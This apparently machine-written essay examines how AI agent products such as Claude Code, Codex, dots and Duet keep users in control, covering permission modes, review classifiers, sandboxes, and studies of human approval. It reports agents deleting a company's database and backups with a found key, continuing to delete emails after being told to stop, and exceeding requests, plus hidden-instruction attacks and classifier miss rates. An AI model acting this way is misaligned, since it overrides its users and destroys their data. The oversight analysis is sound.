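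Large customers can leave quickly too. *OpenAI Slips Codex Into ChatGPT as Microsoft Pulls Claude Code*, a digest from May, cites a report by The Verge that Microsoft had begun cancelling its engineers' Claude Code licences less than six months after handing out thousands. Microsoft is an unusual customer because it owns GitHub and sells its own coding agent.

Many firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's firms paid at least one AI company. Since 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, at least 28.6 percent (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) must have paid both. That is about 70 percent of OpenAI's customers in the sample. Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the overlap was only 16 percent early in the year. The increase suggests that either engineers and sales teams like different products or firms are trying both before they pick one.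 In either case, OpenAI could gain a lot of work from Anthropic without signing up any new customers.

### Training a model for its own product

A company that owns both the model and the harness can also adapt the model to the harness. If the Codex team wanted the agent to finish all five steps of a job without stopping after two to ask whether to continue, it could add an instruction to the prompt. It could also have the model attempt thousands of such jobs inside Codex, score each attempt on whether all five steps were done, and use reinforcement learning to make the successful behaviour more likely. The model would also learn the names and formats of Codex's tools through this training.

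Models can become quite dependent on the harness they are trained with. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. Luna's four extra points in Codex are consistent with some advantage from this kind of training. But Arjmandi's test found no overall benefit from using the maker's harness, so any advantage for the leading models is probably small or limited to certain tasks.

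Product work can influence how a model is trained, so its effects are hard to separate from the model's. At Anthropic, Wu's team turned users' complaints into tests of the agent's behaviour and met often with the people who trained the models. If a complaint about Codex leads OpenAI to train the next GPT model differently, the improvement would count as the model's in a comparison of harnesses, even though a product manager chose the problem. The harness studies may therefore underestimate what product work contributes. They are better evidence that OpenAI couldn't transform Codex just by rewriting its prompts and tools.

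### What results in 2027 could show

The clearest evidence for product leadership would come from testing the same model in different versions of a product. If GLM-5.3-Flash scored 28 in the Codex of November 2026 and 36 in the Codex of June 2027, on the same tasks and settings, the harness would have improved. A tester would need to repeat both runs to rule out luck. Even then, a higher score would show only that the agent worked better, not that people enjoyed using it more.

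Data on what people keep using would be more relevant to the job OpenAI gave Wu. OpenAI could give a new version of the agent to a random half of its users, keep the model and price the same, and compare how many in each half still use the agent two months later. The company can easily run such experiments, but outsiders would learn from them only if it published the results. A lasting increase in use among ChatGPT subscribers who don't program would also support the view that the contest is over this wider audience, especially if Codex's position among professional developers had barely changed.

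A rise in Codex use alone would show much less, because OpenAI was already gaining before Wu arrived. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* describes OpenAI as in slow decline that spring, but the share of Ramp's firms paying OpenAI then rose from 32.3 percent in April to 40.6 percent in September, or about 1.7 points a month, before staying flat in October. If the earlier pace resumed, about half of the firms would be paying OpenAI by April 2027 without any contribution from Wu.

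OpenAI will also have released new models by then, and probably changed its prices again. The shared allowance begins in December, and Shihipar and Lau arrived within weeks of Wu. Anthropic could have an outage or release a disappointing model. With so many possible causes, a rise or fall in the total number of Codex users wouldn't show what effect Wu had.

Her influence would be easier to trace if OpenAI described particular decisions, as Anthropic did in its oral history of Claude Code. If colleagues credited her with a change to how ChatGPT offers people an agent, and an experiment showed that the change kept more people using it, that would be reasonable evidence that hiring her mattered.

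## How agents keep a user in control

Wu's stated aim at OpenAI was to build agents that leave their users in control, and a product can do that in different ways. For example, a user whose agent handles a team's invoices could approve every payment. She could instead set limits in advance, such as allowing payments only to known suppliers and of no more than $500 each. Or she might settle for a record of what the agent has done, with ways to stop it and undo its mistakes. She may also want to cap how much money and computing it uses.

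These controls can't always replace one another. A stop button doesn't help someone who is asleep when the agent goes wrong. A user can undo a spreadsheet entry but not a sent email, and she can recover a payment only if the bank or the recipient cooperates. Prior approval can prevent all of these mistakes, but it takes the user's time even when nothing is wrong, and it works only if she understands the request.

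### Modes and rules in Claude Code

Claude Code's main control is the permission mode, a setting that determines which actions the agent can take without asking. *Permission modes*, in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, describes six modes.

| Mode | What normally happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | It asks before most edits, commands and network requests |
| Accept edits | It edits, moves and deletes files inside the project freely, and asks about most other things |
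| Plan | It explores the code and writes a plan, but can't edit until the user approves |
| Auto | A second model reviews riskier actions in the user's place |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs without a check |

In the earlier example of the shop's discount function, Manual mode could produce five prompts, three for test runs and two for edits. Accept-edits mode would remove the two for edits. In Plan mode, the user makes one larger decision at the start. They read the plan, can rewrite it in a text editor, and choose when approving it whether the agent will ask about each edit. A plan is much quicker to check than a hundred edits, but it can't cover problems the agent discovers only after it starts work.

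Users can also write rules for particular tools and commands. A developer might allow the command that runs the tests, require approval before any push to the server, and deny access to a folder of customer records. Deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that bypasses permissions.

Auto mode is the newest of the six. When Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026, the default settings still required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By late November, most new sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode.

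In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules to each action. It then lets through actions that only read, and most edits inside the project. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, the second model. The classifier normally sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, but not the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions an attacker hides in a web page don't reach it directly. By default it blocks actions such as releasing code to customers, sending sensitive data outside the project, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It allows routine actions, such as installing the packages a project already lists. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

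The classifier also enforces limits that the user types in the conversation. If she writes "don't push", it blocks pushes until she lifts the ban, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has passed. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code doesn't store such a ban as a rule, so the ban, unlike a deny rule, can disappear when the harness summarises a long session.

Permission given in conversation is narrower. The user has to name the branch to approve a forced push, which can overwrite colleagues' work, and her approval normally covers only that push. This difference makes sense because a misunderstood permission can destroy work, which is worse than the time usually wasted by a misunderstood ban.

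Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions. A user who only wanted to stop approving harmless commands may therefore lose some chances to say what she wants. The classifier isn't a substitute for questions unrelated to security, such as which customers should get a discount.

### Sandboxes and automatic review in Codex

OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. On a developer's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically confines the agent to the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Network access is off by default. Cloud tasks run in isolated containers hosted by OpenAI, away from the developer's other files.

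With the usual settings, Codex could fix the discount function without asking for approval, because the edits and tests all stay inside the project. It would have to ask before downloading a package. OpenAI also offers a stricter policy, under which the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and another under which it never asks. If the sandbox is on, an agent that never asks still can't make a forbidden download. It becomes dangerous when it also has full access to the computer.

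Cowork's boundary is easier for office workers to picture. At launch, a user gave it access to one folder, where it read, edited and created files while reporting its progress, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026).

A user running several Codex agents may still get many requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI argues that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission to fetch a web page. It offers automatic review, in which a separate Codex agent assesses each request by the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effects. Requests still go to the user by default. If harmless actions trigger too many reviews, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox so that those actions no longer need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

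The two products are more alike than they appear in their documentation. Claude Code also has a sandbox, and Shihipar told Willison that auto mode judges requests to leave it. The difference most users will notice is that, by default, Codex refers these requests to a person and Claude Code usually refers them to a model.

Programmers can undo an agent's work more easily than other users can. With Git, they can let an agent work for an hour, compare the result with the earlier version, and discard it. But Git can't undo a password leak or restore a customer database that the agent has deleted. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and shows the classifier the result. The classifier also blocks the agent from altering the transcripts of its own sessions, which a developer may need to work out what happened. OpenAI says it keeps detailed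 logs of its own employees' agents for the same purpose.

Both companies have done less to develop controls on spending. Subscription limits cap the computing an agent can use, but it can still use up a week's allowance on one bad idea. *Codex Source Dive (V)*, a walk-through of Codex's source code, mentions long-running goals that track a budget.

### From single edits to whole migrations

Wu's farewell post recalled the shift from manual approval to large code migrations. In July she had told Willison that with the first model in Claude Code, she read every permission prompt extremely carefully and often refused, asking whether the agent had checked a particular file. Shihipar said in the same conversation that he could hardly remember pressing the button to allow an action.

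Approving each edit individually becomes impractical in a migration. If a migration changes 3,000 files and a developer spends ten seconds approving each one, she needs more than eight hours, and ten seconds isn't long enough to judge how an edit fits with the other 2,999. Anthropic had carried out such a project by July, when it rewrote Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, in the programming language Rust. Shihipar said rewrites had become a good idea for teams with a good test suite. The developer in charge of such a project chooses the goal and the tests the new version must pass, then decides whether to release it.

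Wu's team was also reducing the number of changes that people read before release. She said it was working towards "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop". An engineer who owned the core of Claude Code still reviewed every change to it by hand, but an automated reviewer could do the whole review for the outer parts. Reaching that point took more than six months. At first people reviewed everything, and the team ended human review only for files where the automated reviewer was catching every problem. People still controlled the process, but increasingly by deciding which files needed human review. When a faulty change caused an incident, the team added it to the tests for later versions of the automated reviewer.

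The cuts to Claude Code's system prompt also affect how much control the user has. Shihipar said an instruction not to do something has a very strong effect on Claude and can conflict with what the user asks for later, so removing it gives the user more control. But Wu said Anthropic also teaches Claude to make good assumptions when a request is vague. Claude then makes decisions that the user may not know were needed, as happened with Shihipar's game. Deny rules and sandboxes don't depend on Claude's judgement, so they matter more when the prompt leaves more decisions to Claude.

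### Claude Tag and agents that start work themselves

In May 2026, Wu said in an interview at an Anthropic conference that she expected AI to move from reacting to requests to anticipating needs that people hadn't yet expressed (*Anthropic’s Cat Wu on Future AI*). Anthropic taught developers a simple version of this that month in a workshop, *Build a proactive agent workflow with Claude Code*. The agent runs on a schedule, so nobody has to start each job. It looks for requests that the team has already approved, builds the feature, and opens a pull request while the developer sleeps. People still choose which requests to approve and whether to accept the code.

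Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in early summer, applies the idea to teams. It works in Slack, where a team might tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, write a fix for each one, and notify the engineer who last worked on that code. The instruction stays in effect for as long as the channel exists. Wu told Willison that an internal version already produced 65 percent of the pull requests her product engineering team merged. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, by August it could read all the messages in a channel and start investigating without anyone mentioning it, within the permissions, tools and scope the team had configured.

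When a team shares an agent, it is less obvious who its user is. Anyone in the channel can redirect Claude Tag, and if one person tells it to ignore warnings, it remembers that preference for the whole team. Wu said her colleagues were still working out the social rules for several people steering the same session. A company can at least give Claude Tag its own credentials, so that records separate the agent's actions from employees' actions.

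### Claude Duet and dots

Anthropic announced Claude Duet, a proactive agent for individuals, on 21 October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) presents it as an app for professionals and small business owners with too much to keep track of. Duet sends a short brief each morning, watches the user's connected apps during the day, and interrupts only when something needs attention. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes it as part of a contest for a place in people's daily routines. Duet began as a research preview with a waiting list for American subscribers.

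Anthropic promises that Duet checks with the user before acting on her behalf, which would cover emailing a client and presumably changing a shared file. But Anthropic also says that auto mode's classifier approves Duet's actions, and that the model is designed to decide what needs the user, what can wait, and when to check with her first. So the user doesn't approve everything, and what counts as acting for her rather than preparing work depends partly on the model's judgement. Another classifier checks messages for leaks of sensitive information.

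Duet appeared nine days before Wu's last day at Anthropic, and it relies on a safeguard developed for Claude Code. It is unclear what she contributed to Duet itself.

OpenAI's closest product is dots, which it had launched three weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the user gives a dot goals and decides what it may do alone, partly by writing Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before the dot acts. The user can also review the dot's work and pause the dot at any time (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the shop's price-match policy without being asked, but requests the refund only after the user approves.

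That divides the work in much the same way as Duet, where the agent does the research and the user authorises the step that affects someone else. OpenAI puts more emphasis on rules the user writes, while Anthropic puts more on the model's judgement about when to interrupt. Dots were also much easier to get by December, when they reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide.

The same update let dots sign in to websites. *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026) explains that a user approves the first sign-in and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. With the password manager 1Password, OpenAI keeps the password from the model, and passwords are never directly visible to Duet either. This protects against a leaked password but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is inside the account. Someone who lets a dot sign in to a supplier's website to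 fetch an invoice may also have enabled it to place an order there, unless a rule or the separate check stops it. Purchases inside ChatGPT are more tightly controlled, because its Wallet feature completes them only with the user's approval. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Wallet was reaching American Plus subscribers.

### One invoice agent, three designs

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell tools for building an agent that handles invoices. In May, Anthropic offered small businesses ready-made invoicing workflows that connect to QuickBooks and PayPal, according to Releasebot's *Anthropic Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI introduced shared agents for teams in April. According to OpenAI, a team can require these agents to ask for permission before sensitive steps such as editing a spreadsheet or sending an email.

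Suppose a small company receives 200 invoices a month, about ten each working day. For each one, an agent enters the amount in the accounts, emails the supplier a confirmation, and makes the payment. A clerk supervises the agent.

If the agent asks every time, the clerk gets 600 requests a month. At 20 seconds each, answering them takes her 3 hours and 20 minutes. No money leaves without her approval, but invoices wait when she is on holiday, and by the 400th request she may be approving requests without reading them.

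The company could instead set limits. The agent may pay an invoice by itself if the invoice matches an order, comes from a known supplier with unchanged bank details, and is for no more than $500. It can pay at most $2,500 a day this way. If 170 invoices qualify and the clerk spends two minutes on each of the other 30, she needs an hour a month, plus time to write and update the limits. The agent can still pay a small invoice twice. If it starts making bad payments just after the clerk's weekly check, the company could lose up to $12,500 before the next check, which is five days of payments at the daily limit.

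That ceiling holds only if the bank or the payment software enforces it. A ceiling written only in the agent's instructions has the same weakness as "don't push" in a long coding session.

In the last design, the agent pays every invoice and sends a report at five o'clock. The clerk spends two minutes a day reading it, or 40 minutes a month. But if a forged invoice for $18,000 arrives in the morning, the agent will have paid it before she sees the report.

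| Design | Clerk's time per month | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 3 hours 20 minutes | Whatever she approves by mistake |
| Limits in advance | 1 hour, plus upkeep | Up to $12,500 in a week without her approval |
| Act, then report | 40 minutes | Whatever is in the account |

On these numbers, replacing constant approval with limits saves the clerk 2 hours and 20 minutes a month. Removing the limits saves only another 20 minutes, worth about $13 if her time costs $40 an hour, and exposes the whole account. If the limits were badly chosen and only 60 invoices qualified, she would spend 4 hours and 40 minutes on the rest, more than if the agent asked every time.

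The company can use a different design for each of the three steps. Entries in the accounts are easy to reverse, so the agent could make them and report afterwards. Payments need limits, and the clerk might want to see any email that disputes a bill.

### When the worker, the employer and OpenAI disagree

Codex and Claude Code let administrators override individual users, so if the clerk wants fewer interruptions but her employer wants a manager to approve every payment over $500, the employer will usually win. In Codex, a company can forbid the setting under which the agent never asks for approval, according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026). The company's own policy for automatic review also takes precedence over the employee's. Claude Code administrators can switch auto mode off, or require a person's approval for a connected tool, such as a payment service,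 even in auto mode.

These settings mostly prevent employees from being less careful than the company wants. An employee who wants to be more careful can usually choose a stricter mode. Her employer could still make that choice impractical by giving her 2,000 invoices a month and no extra time for approvals. If each invoice required three approvals of 20 seconds each, she would spend more than 33 hours a month on them.

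OpenAI has its own interest in getting more people to give work to agents, and it can pursue that interest without overruling anyone because it chooses the defaults. OpenAI says dots became available in eligible Enterprise workspaces from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out, so an employer who hadn't thought about the matter had effectively agreed. Anthropic also used this power by making auto mode the default in Claude Code. People who had saved a different mode kept it, although on some plans they saw a one-time prompt offering to switch.

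In the invoice example, OpenAI would decide which controls exist and their default settings, the employer would decide how far anyone may loosen them, and the clerk would choose from the settings the employer allows. If the agent pays a $450 invoice that the clerk would have questioned, it may still be following her employer's limit, even though she is the one using it.

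## Do users really control the agents they approve?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures showing that people approve nearly every permission prompt. In tests that year by several groups of researchers, people supervising agents often missed harmful actions or faulty work that the researchers had planted.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and that 62 percent of users had at some point used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

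A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve almost all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests to leave the Codex sandbox. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans they saw but only 3 percent of individual actions, which suggests that people engage more when the agent describes what it is going to build, though many of the plan rejections may have been requests for changes.

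People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions they did so more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

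Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they step in before damage occurs. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

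Claude also stopped on its own, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11 percent. Users may therefore have more influence when they answer questions about which approach to take than when they respond to permission prompts, which is a reason to worry that auto mode discourages Claude from asking such questions. Claude itself classified the stops and interruptions, so the percentages are approximate.

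OpenAI's figures describe its own staff. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person had to deal with only three requests. Trębacz and colleagues give no figure for how often people refuse requests or interrupt Codex. They found that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything a program can do.

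### Do supervisors notice mistakes?

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

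The testers weren't protecting their own code, and people with something to lose would probably refuse more dangerous commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than that. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, while 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that having to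 click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

Checking finished work is also difficult. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six small Python tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. After 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

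People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. A visible failure also seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven is a small sample, and some tasks were much harder than others.

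Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline in attention on real projects. They followed 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell over that period. The reviewers may have been getting careless, but the agents' code may also have been improving, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality.

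In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks on manipulative websites themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. Supervising helped them avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

### What was missing when agents caused damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including accidents, demonstrated attacks and security weaknesses. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the damage was unrecoverable. These figures don't show how often agents go wrong, since people mostly report dramatic failures.

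In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's database, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS and the model as Claude Opus. By that account, the agent found an access key in the code during a routine task, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too. PocketOS had neither a key with narrower permissions nor a backup that the agent couldn't reach. A stop button would have been little use, because the accident took nine seconds and few people could read what was happening and react in that time.

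*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) describes another case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She had no rule outside the model to enforce her instruction. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text during a long session, a problem that making the model more obedient would not fix.

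A third incident involved a misunderstanding of where files were. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted that many files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the mishandling of junctions, which are folders that redirect to another location. Deleting what appears to be inside a junction can remove files somewhere else. A system that held deletions for review would have let the developer restore the files. Codex users have complained of accidents too. In lasertiger, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a customer says one cost more than $10,000.

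In 21 of the 290 reports, attackers influenced the agent by hiding instructions in material it read. Some of those agents leaked passwords or other secrets, which restoring a backup cannot undo. The most reliable protection is to keep secrets away from an agent that reads untrusted material, or to prevent it from sending data out.

### The argument over prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that frequent approval prompts make people less safe, because users tire of them and approve without reading, write rules that are far too broad, or switch the protection off. Wu made a similar argument in July, while she was still at Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes her as saying that with auto mode, the risks from hidden instructions and data theft were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

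Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

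The opposing view is that a person who stops seeing prompts also stops making decisions. The company writes the default rules, and a model decides how they apply. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 percent of respondents refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. If the prompts disappeared, these respondents would lose the chance to decide each time, even if other people ignore them.

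Anthropic's own tests support this concern. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite a branch's history, even though the user could judge better than a model whether she meant that.

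Anthropic replies that the classifier should be compared with what people really do. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who want to be asked for approval can choose Manual mode, but most probably keep the default.

Defenders of human approval can also blame the prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a file called report.csv and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the agent put in the file.

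With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. When the prompt repeated the user's original restriction and explained the effect of the whole sequence, they approved 24.2 percent. When it presented the same facts as a plain log, they approved 32.5 percent, so most of the improvement came from having the information, and the further gain from organising it could be due to chance. Better prompts also increased the median decision time from about 16 seconds to 33. Users could reasonably spend that long on each request if they had three a day, but not if they had 300.

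Another proposal is to keep supervisors alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether people catch them, rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly work without AI. These measures could suit a company that employs people to supervise agents, but someone using an agent to organise a holiday is unlikely to put up with them.

Willison accepts that constant prompts don't work but isn't ready to rely on the classifier, which missed 11 percent of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. He wants more independent tests of its resistance to hidden instructions. Anthropic had commissioned one, in which all 720 attacks failed against three Claude models in auto mode and 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. Even without permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent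 of the time on average, so most of the resistance in that test seems to have come from the models, with auto mode adding little. The testers used their own browser connection, which left out some of both companies' safeguards, and OpenAI had since updated its reviewer.

Willison would prefer agents that can't reach data or tools they could misuse. That protects the user even when she is tired and the classifier is wrong. A user can decide what to put within an agent's reach once, when she has time to think, instead of hundreds of times during her work, though this doesn't settle who should make that decision.

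### A hypothetical week of 700 million decisions

If the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work each had to answer 20 permission prompts a week, they would make 700 million decisions. If one requested action in 10,000 were harmful, 70,000 of those decisions would be about harmful actions. The number of prompts and the rate of harm are both invented.

The table applies catch rates from the studies to those 70,000 actions. It then adds a hard limit, such as a sandbox that nobody can lift by clicking "approve", based on the assumption that this blocks 80 percent of the harmful actions. The last column is based on the assumption that people can undo 60 percent of the remaining damage, roughly the recoverable share in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

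| Who decides | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions that pass | With a hard limit as well | Permanent damage after undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, at the rate in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | 60,500 | 12,100 | 4,800 |
| People who see the consequences, at the rate Hossain and colleagues found | 75.8% | 16,900 | 3,400 | 1,400 |
| Auto mode, at its rate on real excessive actions | 83% | 11,900 | 2,400 | 950 |
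| Auto mode, at the rate in Anthropic's experiment | 89% | 7,700 | 1,500 | 620 |

With a hard limit, even the inattentive people in the top row let through about as many harmful actions as auto mode alone does at the 83 percent rate. Combining a limit, a good reviewer and undo works far better than any one of them alone. The real benefit could be smaller, because a limit may stop the same obvious mistakes that a reviewer would catch.

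The usual Codex sandbox wouldn't count as a hard limit here, because it no longer protects against a harmful action once the user approves the agent's request to run it outside the sandbox.

Automatic review also blocks some harmless actions. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, which would mean about 2.8 million such blocks each week. Most would require only a retry. A more serious problem is that people who no longer have to answer prompts may give agents more work. If the number of actions grew fivefold, auto mode would let through 59,500 harmful ones even if it still caught 83 percent of them. That is almost as many as the inattentive people let through at the original volume.

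Zhong and colleagues built and tested an undo system that covers only files. It holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and lets the agent check and reverse its own commands. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed the user less.

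### When the user isn't a programmer

Programmers at least have a chance of understanding a command. An office worker whose agent asks to run a script called setup.py can't tell whether it will format a spreadsheet or delete a folder. In the small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1 percent. Frequent use of agents made no clear difference, so people may not learn to supervise just by delegating more.

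Describing actions in plain language doesn't solve the problem either. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another saw only the ten actions that a model selected for review, including all seven excessive ones. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

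People who decided every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones, and those with the automatic reviewer blocked 53.9 percent. People who set their own rules blocked only about 40 percent. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, and approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked. All three groups reported a high level of control.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well welcome. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment. Still, the automatic reviewer flagged every excessive action, and people approved almost half of them. Showing fewer prompts isn't enough if people assume that whatever the assistant suggests is part of the job.

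Non-programmers have knowledge that a model may lack. A clerk who has no way to judge a shell command may remember that a supplier never changes its bank details by email, so she can judge a change to those details if the prompt shows the new account number next to the old one.

This matters more as automatic approval spreads beyond programming. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety data it published with the change in August came only from Claude Code. A model that recognises dangerous commands well may be worse at recognising an email that reveals a colleague's salary.

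### Harm to other people

An agent can do exactly what its user asks and still harm someone else. A landlord might tell an agent to reject every applicant with children, or a manager might ask it to search an employee's private messages. More approval prompts wouldn't help, because the user answering them wants the action to go ahead.

Automatic review may not help either. OpenAI's reviewer approves some risky actions because the user has explicitly requested them. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions counted only harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, so auto mode's better result doesn't cover cases like the landlord's or the manager's. Anthropic has some rules that the user can't override in conversation, such as a ban on sending secrets outside the company, but these mostly protect the user and her employer.

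The model may refuse a harmful request, but only if it recognises the harm while working. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on tasks in which a page they had to open contained evidence that the task would hurt someone. The agents refused when the researchers stated the harm directly. When the evidence was only on the screen, DeepSeek models opened the page every time but still completed the harmful action in 39 to 87 percent of runs. When the evidence was in an email that the task didn't require the agent to read, one DeepSeek version that reasons before acting opened it in 48 percent of runs. It did harm in 14 percent of those runs, compared with 88 percent of the runs in which it didn't open the email.
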